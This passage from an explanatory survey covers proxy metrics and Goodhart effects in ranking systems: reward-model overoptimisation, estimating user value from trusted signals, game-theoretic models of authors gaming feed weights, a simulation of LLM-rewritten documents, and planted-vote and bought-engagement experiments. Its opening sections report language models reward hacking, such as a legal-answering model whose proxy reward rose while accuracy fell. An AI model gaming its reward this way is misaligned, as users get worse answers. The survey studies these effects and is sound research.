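In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict the labels. They then optimised answers against these proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave those answers.

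They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the team measured the distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different answers before and after. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Taking d as the square root of this divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

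R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when picking from about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 when picking from 60,000. The researchers settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

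Larger proxies and more training data gave better results and less overoptimisation. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early.

The simple model of value plus normal error explains the first part of these curves, because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is nearly proportional to d. The model cannot explain the decline. Heavy-tailed errors could, but Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore suspect that errors depend on value, because the answers that best exploit a reward model's mistakes are also bad answers. Gao's team likewise attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

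Later work found the same pattern in tasks with correct answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found with several reward models that accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. It proposes subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score, for the same reason that a new post's noisy score should be discounted more.

In some systems, optimizing a proxy lowers quality without improving it first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that answers legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its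 answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the decline as a winner's curse, like that of a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize. They argue that as n grows in best-of-n, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, but the curve can turn more than once if quality goes up and down several times across the range of scores. When the curve has a single peak, a developer can find it by checking a sample of answers against a better judge, then choose n accordingly.

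Where a proxy's errors fall matters as well as how large they are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a proxy that is inaccurate among the best answers can look acceptable under light optimisation and then fail as optimisation increases. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to maximise.

Gao's team could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model the gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

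σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and log(pM) is smaller sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons therefore gains nothing by optimising harder, and risks overoptimisation.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, far more than a straight line or a simple square root, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Under this rule with p = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 40%.

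Even that rule is optimistic for a social media platform, because it assumes that each comparison is an unbiased but noisy measure of which answer is better, so that errors average out. A platform that collects 500 times as many angry replies only learns more precisely what makes people reply angrily. The gold models similarly leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Inferring value from a trusted signal

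All these models assume that the true value is known, but a platform doesn't know it and usually sets its weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose treating value as a hidden variable and estimating it from behaviour, as psychologists infer personality from questionnaire answers. The platform would then rank items by the probability that the user values them, given everything the user does.

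The hidden variable gets its meaning from an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button on notifications, and the assumption was that nobody presses it on something they value.

A simplified example with invented rates shows how the anchor helps interpret other signals. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 1% of all notifications, half of all notifications are unwanted. If they press it on 0.14% of the notifications that lead to a reply, 7% of those (0.14/2) were unwanted, so a reply indicates a 93% probability that the person valued the notification. The same calculation works for clicks, retweets or any other action.

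The real model also represents how actions depend on one another, since users must open a tweet before they can reply to it. It links the actions in a network, fitted to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithms had sent to millions of users. If the chance that a user values a notification is assumed to be 50% at the start, a click raises it to 65%, watching a video to 77%, following a link to 84% and a reply to 93%. A retweet was stronger evidence than a reply. Twitter's 2023 feed formula, by contrast, gave a reply 13.5 times the weight of a retweet, although those weights also reflected how often people take each action.

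The model could also combine signals in ways that a weighted sum cannot. A long session in the app suggested a 91% chance of value if it followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but 64% if it followed a click inside the app, where the user was already spending time.

These results depended heavily on the network. When the authors treated all actions as independent given value, most of the estimates were impossible negative probabilities. When they left out the link between opening a notification and pressing "See less often", most actions appeared to be evidence against value. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. With that link added, the signals came out in roughly the order the authors expected, but they did not test whether users were happier with the resulting recommendations.

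The most serious objection is that the result depends entirely on the trusted signal. In the simplified example, the calculation assumes that people who reply to something they don't value press the button as often as other dissatisfied users. But someone who has just written an angry reply may feel no need to press it. If these users press it a tenth as often, the same 0.14% means that 70% of the notifications with replies were unwanted, instead of 7%. The data on button presses and replies would be identical in both cases. The study of X by Epstein and colleagues, in which replies matched users' values much less closely than likes did, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

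Choosing a positive anchor would not remove the problem. The authors considered likes but rejected them because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They also had to make rough assumptions about how much people valued different batches of notifications. One was that nobody valued any of the notifications Twitter had sent at random.

Their method replaces a dozen arbitrary weights with a few stated assumptions that others can check. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys of what content users value, and asking users why they press particular buttons.

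## Game theory: how authors respond to the weights

In X's weights of August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much as a like. An author who learns this can start writing posts to attract replies. Game theory predicts what authors will do, given the weights and what other authors do. The basic result comes from the economics of pay.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Some reformers wanted to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed when this objection holds. Rewarding a measured task makes people work harder at it, but if tasks compete for the same time and energy, the reward also draws effort away from whatever the employer cannot measure.

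In an invented example, an author divides effort between provoking replies (r) and checking facts (f). The author enjoys both, but each gets more tiring the more the author does of either. The platform adds a reward α for each unit of effort spent on replies, so the author maximises

(1 + α)r + f − ½r² − ½f² − ½rf

With no reward, the author puts ⅔ of a unit of effort into each task. A reward of ½ raises reply effort to 1⅓ and cuts fact-checking to ⅓. With a reward of 1, the author puts 2 units into replies and none into fact-checking. Total effort is then 50% higher than with no reward, so a platform that looked only at activity would count the change as an improvement.

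If the platform can measure reply effort exactly, the best reward is

α = (value of a unit of reply effort) − (value of a unit of fact-checking) × (fact-checking lost per extra unit of reply effort)

In the example, each extra unit of reply effort displaces half a unit of fact-checking. If users value the two equally, at 1 per unit, the best reward for replies is ½. If they value fact-checking twice as much, the best reward is zero. If they value it more than that, the platform should penalise replies even though users value them. Noisy measurement brings the best reward closer to zero when authors dislike risk.

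Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which the best contract contains no bonus. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. If the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, any bonus for speed does harm. People who post for pleasure would likewise work without a bonus, unlike a company that posts only for income.

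The result reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. An author who has researched a subject may find it easier to start a discussion about it, and a reward for replies would then encourage research too.

Unlike an employer, who can pay every worker the same flat wage, a platform can't give every author equal attention, because some post has to come first in the feed. Authors therefore compete, and what one gains from gaming the metrics depends on what the others do.

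### Choosing weights when authors compete

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model this competition with two authors and one user. One post is worth more to the user than the other. For each signal j, such as likes or replies, the platform's prediction for author i's post is

yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i)

Here v is the post's value, b is the user's tendency to give that signal for reasons other than value, ξ is random prediction error and e is the author's effort to raise the signal. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and puts the higher-scoring post first. Each author wants first place but would rather put in less effort.

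Three properties describe a signal:

- Value-faithfulness is the average gap between the signal on the better post and on the worse one, before either author games it.
- Variance is the noise in the prediction, which tends to be larger for signals with little past data.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs an author to push the signal up. The cost rises with the square of the effort.

For the user, the best weight on a signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. A faithful signal should therefore get little weight if the platform cannot predict it well. In this model, authors' effort to push signals up only makes them worse off, so the best weights for authors are those that give them the least reason to make that effort.

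The table uses invented numbers to apply the model to three signals. An honest early vote reflects value as well as a like does, but early votes are noisy because there are few of them, and a few friends can easily supply them. Only the ratios between weights matter, so likes have a weight of 1 in the last two columns.

| Signal | Value-faithfulness | Variance | Cost of pushing it up | Best weight for users | Best weight for authors |
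|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Early vote | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

With the users' weights, the better post comes first 81% of the time. If the platform ignores noise and uses value-faithfulness as the weight, the share falls to 76%. If the platform raises the weight of a reply to ten times that of a like and leaves the other weights unchanged, the share falls to 67%.

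How hard a signal is to push up doesn't affect the users' column. In the example, both authors put twice as much effort into replies as into likes, and four times as much into early votes. But an extra point of score has the same chance of changing the order for either author, and each signal is equally hard for both to push up. They therefore make exactly the same effort, which cancels out, and the user sees the same ranking as if neither had tried.

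Authors still waste effort trying to outrank each other. The weights that are best for authors rely almost entirely on likes, the hardest signal to inflate, and reduce the effort spent on gaming by more than a third. With these weights, the better post ranks first 78% of the time. Noise affects authors less predictably than it affects users. Authors waste little effort when the ranking is close to random, because effort hardly changes the outcome, or when it is very precise, because the order is already settled.

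The cancellation depends on gaming being equally easy for all authors, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose the worse author has friends who add early votes worth three times the usual gap between the posts, and the better author adds none. With the users' weights, the chance that the better post comes first drops from 81% to 67%. If the platform dropped early votes and kept the other two weights, the chance would be 79% with or without the friends. When some authors can game a signal more easily than others, users also have a reason to want less weight on it.

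The cancellation also fails if effort changes what a post is worth. Milli and colleagues point out that their result would not hold if authors' effort improved quality. It would also not hold if effort made posts worse. An author who insults people to provoke replies wastes time and also lowers the quality of the post.

They tested the formula for users on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the trusted signal and measured each reaction's value-faithfulness by its correlation with "love". They estimated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links. For comparison, they ranked the same links with Facebook's weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes, and with weights that ignored noise.

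The new weights put more value at the top of the ranking than either alternative did. This is partly circular, since the researchers defined value by the same reactions. It is more persuasive that the top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites, although the formula used no information about either. But the researchers tested the weights only by re-ranking old links. The people who wrote those links had been responding to Facebook's real weights, and nobody knows what they would have written under the new ones.

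### Quality and clickbait together

Authors in that model cannot change the value of their posts. In a model by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, they can, and users can leave. The game has four steps:

1. Each author chooses how much quality and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline, to put into a post. Both raise engagement. Quality benefits the user and tricks do the opposite, but tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement.
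2. A user arrives, with some level of tolerance for tricks.
3. The platform picks the post with the highest engagement among those the user would find worth the time.
4. The user reads it, or leaves if no post is worth reading. An author earns 1 if the platform picks their post and pays the costs either way.

In a simple version, a post made with no effort gives the user a benefit of 1. Each unit of quality adds 1 to the benefit, and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. A unit of either adds 1 to engagement. A unit of quality takes the author 1 unit of effort, and a unit of tricks takes 0.5.

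An author who wants more engagement starts with tricks, because they cost less than quality. One unit of tricks reduces the user's benefit to zero, and any more would drive the user away unless the author added a unit of quality for every extra unit of tricks. The most expensive post worth making costs 1, the whole value of being picked, and contains ⅓ of a unit of quality and 1⅓ units of tricks. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and authors include quality only so that they can add more tricks without losing the user.

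This also explains the paper's oddest result, that making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people read. Tricks and quality go together like printers and ink, so when one becomes dearer, authors buy less of both. The table gives the averages for two authors in the simple version. (Each author has to vary their posts at random, because a rival could narrowly outdo any predictable choice.)

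| Ranking method | Cost of a unit of tricks | Average quality of the post read | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | less than 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | any | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Random ranking is much better for users than engagement ranking here. Under random ranking, authors put no quality into their posts, but they have no reason to add tricks either, so the user keeps the full benefit of an effortless post. Under engagement ranking, authors add tricks that take away nearly all of that benefit.

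Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, engagement ranking is always worse for users than random ranking if all users have the same tolerance and an effortless post is worth reading. If an effortless post is worth nothing, users get zero benefit under both methods. When users' tolerance varies, either method can be better for users. An author who wants to reach both fussy and tolerant users has to satisfy the fussy ones, which gives the tolerant ones some benefit. If the two groups differ too much in tolerance, authors target one or the other and that benefit shrinks.

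Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality, but only if users differ. If there are many groups with very different tolerances, each author can hope to win only a few users and so invests little.

The result that quality and tricks rise together depends on users being able to judge a post before they spend time on it, but real clickbait works because they can't. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models the trial audiences that short-video platforms use to test new uploads. It describes producers who work on the cover and the first three seconds because the trial measures those. These producers have little reason to improve the rest of the video unless disappointed viewers learn to avoid their accounts.

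The reason random ranking looks good is also questionable. A feed of effortless posts may be pleasant if friends write them, but much less so if the effort would have gone into reporting or teaching. The comparison leaves out spam, which takes almost no effort to make and which random ranking would show as often as any other post.

#### The check against Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used how angry the author seemed to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a proxy for tricks, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality.

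Angrier tweets had more likes, but the link was weak. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets it was 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for other tweets 0.05 and practically zero. The researchers suggest that different readers may use the anger scale differently, which would make any pattern harder to detect.

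More seriously, likes are a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the data would look the same even if angry tweets were no better than others. Many other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, also went with more likes, which suggests that people may simply like emotional tweets. The data are therefore compatible with the model but provide only a weak test of it.

### Whether publishing the weights helps

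Based on their model, Immorlica and colleagues encourage platforms to publish their algorithms, as Twitter did in 2023. Authors who don't know the weights have to spend effort working them out, so publishing the weights makes tricks easier, and in the model, easier tricks raise the quality of what people read.

In the table above, when the cost of tricks falls from 0.5 to 0, average quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67, but the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to 0 because the extra tricks more than cancel out the extra quality. Even the gain in quality is uncertain when users differ. The paper includes cases with zero-cost tricks in which average quality is at most 1/N, where N is the number of user groups, compared with ⅔ under quality ranking.

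In the model by Milli and colleagues, making gaming easier harms authors and doesn't affect users. If publishing the weights halved the effort needed to raise every signal, authors would waste twice as much effort on gaming and the ranking would stay the same. Publication could help users, though, if it removed an unfair advantage. Agencies that run experiments constantly can work out hidden weights, while an amateur who writes well probably can't, and publication gives both the same information.

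*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) makes the best-developed case for secrecy. It traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict the questions. In a modern example, US News published its formula for ranking law schools, and some schools responded by cutting their full-time student numbers to raise the average test score, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

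Uncertainty about the weights can lead authors to balance their effort. Suppose an author has four hours to divide between two tasks. If the platform announces that the first task earns 3 points an hour and the second earns 1, the author spends all four hours on the first and gets 12 points. If a coin toss will decide which task earns 3 and which earns 1, four hours on either task will bring 12 points or 4, and two hours on each will bring 8 for certain. The average is 8 either way, so an author who dislikes risk splits the time evenly. The platform can explain all this to authors, since only the result of the toss has to stay unknown.

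Ederer and colleagues find that uncertainty about the weights works only if the author dislikes risk enough to hedge, the author knows more than the designer about which task is easier, and the designer cares strongly about balance between the tasks. If any of these conditions is missing, some transparent scheme does better, because authors want compensation for the risk.

Feeds seem to meet these conditions only partly. If the platform draws its weights at random for each post, someone who posts ten times a day faces little risk, because the results average out, and so has little reason to hedge. If it keeps the same hidden weights for months, frequent posters can discover them by trial and error. Uncertainty should most affect people who post rarely and care how each post does, and they are probably not the main problem.

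*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models hiring and finds a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from publishing its algorithm, and some in which publication even makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate. But the people being assessed are not always better off. Huang says in a summary from Carnegie Mellon University that the results extend to other cases in which a firm tries to learn private information about individuals. Feeds fit that description loosely at best, because a platform is trying to judge posts rather than people.

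These models cover only gaming, so they leave out the chance that outsiders will find mistakes in published weights, which is a separate reason to publish them. On gaming alone, theory does not generally favour either publishing the weights or keeping them secret. The better choice depends on who can already work out the weights and on whether their gaming merely wastes effort or makes posts worse.

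### Repeated rewriting for a fixed ranker

Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a state in which no author could do better by changing strategy alone. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) takes this approach but acknowledges that it assumes perfect information and unchanging behaviour, whereas real authors get limited feedback and adapt over time. A simulation can model how they adapt.

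CHASE, the August 2026 simulation by Gao and colleagues at Berkeley and Zhejiang University, does this with documents that compete for the attention of a language model. Such a model often chooses which sources to cite in an answer. The researchers took 20 queries in each of six subject areas, with five to ten documents per query, and repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query, five times in shuffled order.
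2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations. It picks the five features that best distinguish the winners.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. Every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

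The main measure is the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality score. The table shows this correlation and the average quality score (out of 5) at the start and after 20 rounds.

| Subject area | Correlation, start | Correlation, end | Quality, start | Quality, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
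| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The rewriting weakened the correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, as Goodhart's law predicts. Quality itself changed little, and it rose in retail. The clearest practical harm was in general web questions, where answers written from the documents covered about 15 percentage points less of what a complete answer should include.

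To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop in correlation, the researchers repeated the process in three areas with randomly chosen targets. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail (−0.047 in the main run), +0.014 in debate (−0.065) and −0.036 in news (−0.104). This supports their explanation, although the debate control started at only 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

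The correlations were weak from the start and changed unevenly. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the beginning, and then dropped to 0.060 over the last five. News would have been an exception if the simulation had stopped before that drop. In retail, the correlation fell to 0.008 within five rounds and later partly recovered. The agreement among all six areas is better evidence than the size of any one change.

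Other checks were more reassuring. Documents that the ranker cited in its answers outranked uncited ones about 85% of the time, so a higher rank did bring visibility. A separate model examined 3,472 rewrites and found invented material in 3.4% of them. Three people rated 60 of the documents, and their scores correlated moderately with Claude's (0.58).

### From simulated to human authors

CHASE is evidence that a measure can lose some of its meaning even when no author is dishonest. The rewriting model only copied what winners had in common, with no intent to deceive and no planning beyond the current round. Much of the advice given to human authors also recommends copying what winners have in common.

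The simulation is weaker evidence of how fast or how far this would go with people. Human authors have to guess what the winners have in common from a few noisy results, which would slow them down. But they can also lie, buy votes, copy a rival's work or give up, and CHASE allows none of these. The rewriting model also couldn't do new research, the most obvious honest way to improve a document. The ranker never changed, whereas real platforms retrain their models and revise their weights.

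A simulation's results also depend on how its designers make the actors behave. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) presents a simulated benchmark in which the actors on a platform adapt to its policies. A policy that pursued only engagement did badly, and the paper recommends that managers look at engagement together with signs of gaming and moderators' workload. This is sensible, but the paper describes the benchmark as formalising an intuition, so the results cannot confirm that intuition.

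A direct test would be to change the weights for some authors and see what they write, but Milli and colleagues explain why platforms find this difficult. Authors take time to adapt, and they learn from one another, so those in the comparison group may change their behaviour too. The test can also interfere with the experiments that platforms constantly run on users. As a partial substitute, Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether new weights favour low-quality sources, since that would give authors a reason to produce more low-quality content.

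## Field experiments on planted votes and bought engagement

Only a platform can change its weights, but a researcher can plant a single vote on a post and see its effect. The researcher has to choose the posts at random, because early votes normally go to good posts, which would have done well anyway. With random choice, the posts with a planted vote are as good on average as those without one, so any large difference in their final scores must come from the vote.

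### One vote on a comment or a post

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Social influence bias*. Over five months on an unnamed news-sharing site similar to Reddit, they picked comments at random and gave each an upvote or a downvote as soon as it appeared. A planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, and those with a planted upvote were 30% more likely to end with a very high rating.

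Planted downvotes led some users to add downvotes of their own and others to add upvotes, apparently to correct the rating, and the two reactions cancelled out. No comparable correction offset the planted upvotes.

A planted vote might change people's opinions or change who votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could compare these possibilities because they observed the same users many times. They found little sign that planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Planted upvotes and downvotes also both drew more people into voting, which tended to raise scores because the site's users generally preferred upvoting. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research, who had done earlier work on social influence, wondered in MIT News whether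 that preference was peculiar to the site. The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT, general news or "fun".

In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), Glenski, Johnston and Weninger moved the experiment to Reddit, where votes also affect what people see. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program selected the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal chances. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. The researchers then subtracted their own vote from the score.

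Across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and the chance of reaching at least 2,000 by 24.6%. One downvote lowered the final score by 5.15% on average but did not reduce the chance of a very high score.

Most posts gained nothing from the upvote. The median score stayed at 2, although a downvote lowered it to 1. The gains came mainly from higher-scoring posts, where a few huge scores can sway an average, so the researchers also compared the groups without the top 1% of posts and with tests less sensitive to extreme scores. The groups still differed clearly. The 24.6% figure is less certain, because few posts reach 2,000. If one untreated post in 1,000 did so, the figure would amount to about 39 posts against 31, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

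A vote cast after an hour affected a post's average score about as much as an immediate one. Glenski and colleagues suggest that a single vote may matter because so few people vote. They estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a parallel experiment on Reddit comments. An upvote made no significant difference to a comment's average score. A downvote lowered the average score by 37.4% and cut the chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 46.6%. Timing mattered more for comments than for posts, and an upvote delayed by an hour had no significant effect.

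The comment data need more caution than the post data. The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, but the three groups add up to 96,486, with 35,704 comments upvoted and 28,952 left alone. If each comment had an equal chance of landing in any group, groups of this size would normally differ by a few hundred. Some comments probably dropped out after the program had assigned them to a group, and the results could be wrong if the missing comments were unusual.

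| Experiment | Order of items on the site | Effect of an upvote on the average score | Effect of a downvote on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | By recency | +25% | No significant change |
| Reddit posts | By votes | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments | By votes, among replies to the same post or comment | No significant change | −37.4% |

### How one vote leads to more

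Glenski and Weninger attribute most of a planted upvote's effect on Reddit posts to a feedback loop. The upvote raises a post's score, and the higher score moves the post up the page, where more people see it. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so the new viewers raise the score again.

If each upvote brings a post 10 extra viewers and 5% of viewers upvote it, one planted vote leads to 0.5 more votes, which lead to 0.25 more, and so on. The total, including the planted vote, is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If each upvote instead brings 18 extra viewers, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A fairly small difference in exposure or appeal can therefore determine whether a planted vote leads to few further votes or many. This fits the finding that the typical post gained nothing while some gained a lot.

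A planted vote can also work through herding, in which people become more likely to upvote an item because they see that others liked it. Researchers cannot separate herding from the effect of a better position using final vote counts alone. If 100 people see a post and 5% upvote it, it gets 5 votes. It would get 6.6 votes on average if herding raised the share to 6.6%, or if a better position raised the audience to 132. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used listed comments by recency, so a vote could not move a comment up the page, and their result reflects herding. On Reddit, both effects could occur at once.

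Two smaller experiments compared herding and position directly. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed online workers a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. They first used randomly ordered lists without vote counts to estimate the effects of position and content. In their model, the chance of a vote is

(chance that a person looks at that position) × (chance that a person who looks likes the story)

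A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. When the researchers then showed new participants the counts of earlier participants' votes, the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or content did. The counts also seemed to affect people's judgement. Participants voted for 66% of the stories whose full text they opened when they could see the counts, and 50% when they could not. But participants who saw the counts opened fewer stories, and may have opened only those they were likely to vote for.

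Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, found an even greater difference between the effects of position and vote counts. They showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotated the same ten posts through different positions, and hid the vote and comment counts in some versions. Moving a post from first place to between sixth and tenth cut the odds that a participant would choose to read it by about 40%. For example, if 20% of participants would choose a post in first place, about 13% would choose it lower down. Only 27 participants said position had influenced them.

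Visible counts had no significant effect in this experiment. But posts in the popular feed already have many votes, so the counts did little to distinguish them. Herding may be stronger among new posts, where readers can see that one post has a vote and another has none.

Position may also explain why the studies disagree about downvotes. On the site that sorted by recency, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so users could see the downvote and counter it with an upvote. On Reddit, a downvoted item sinks, and people who might have defended it never see it. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote in a long thread could hide a comment.

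The sites differed in other ways too. The unnamed site had a network of friends, and Watts described the people who corrected planted downvotes as friends. Reddit users seldom had such ties. None of these experiments changed one feature of a site at a time, so the explanation based on position is plausible but untested.

### Buying engagement in bulk

Commercial sellers offer fake engagement in far larger quantities than one vote. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested platforms' defences six times since 2019 by buying from such sellers. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025.

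The team published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, then bought engagement for them. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, a total of 99,045 interactions, which the team traced to 30,011 accounts. The report gives the cost as €252, about a quarter of a cent per interaction. Its summary gives the same €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the exact price is uncertain, but it was clearly very low.

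The table shows how much of the fake engagement was gone four weeks after the purchase, and how many of the accounts behind it were gone after five weeks.

| Platform | Engagement gone, 2024 | Engagement gone, 2025 | Accounts gone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 38% | 57% | 82% |
| YouTube | 21% | 44% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Facebook | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| TikTok | 0% | 17% or 32% | 4% |
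| Instagram | 1% | 16% | 22% |
| Bluesky | – | 0% | 55% |

(For TikTok in 2025, the report's text and its table disagree.)

Removal improved on every platform the team tested in both years. On average, platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. But removing an account does not always remove its likes. VKontakte deleted almost all the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half without any loss of engagement. A platform could also display a fake like but ignore it in the ranking, and an outsider would not be able to tell.

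Five weeks after the purchase, the team filed user reports on a sample of the fake accounts. No platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts within five days. TikTok was the only company to discuss the results with the team. It removed the fake activity from the posts the team had shown it, but not from the team's other posts.

The test measured whether the fake engagement was delivered and remained on the posts, but not whether it brought them more real viewers. To find that out, the team would have needed similar posts without bought engagement for comparison and a way to tell real views from the 27,653 fake ones.

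The four-week figures are also a poor guide to early engagement. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of their orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. How widely a feed shows a post is usually settled well before the fourth week, so removing fake likes then may come too late to affect its reach. Slower delivery may protect the ranking more than one would expect from the removal figures.

The advertising test came closer to measuring reach. The team spent €130 on advertisements from fake accounts on five of the platforms and got 206,234 views but only 200 likes. They then spent €121 on 17,442 fake comments for the same advertisements. Because the platforms were selling the reach, the result does not show how fake likes affect an ordinary post.

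### Groups that trade likes and comments

Authors can also trade engagement with each other. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2026) studies groups of Instagram influencers who meet in Telegram chat rooms. Before members can submit a post, they have to like the last few posts others submitted, usually five, and write a meaningful comment on each. Software enforces the rule. Instagram prohibits such groups and has shut down some with hundreds of thousands of members.

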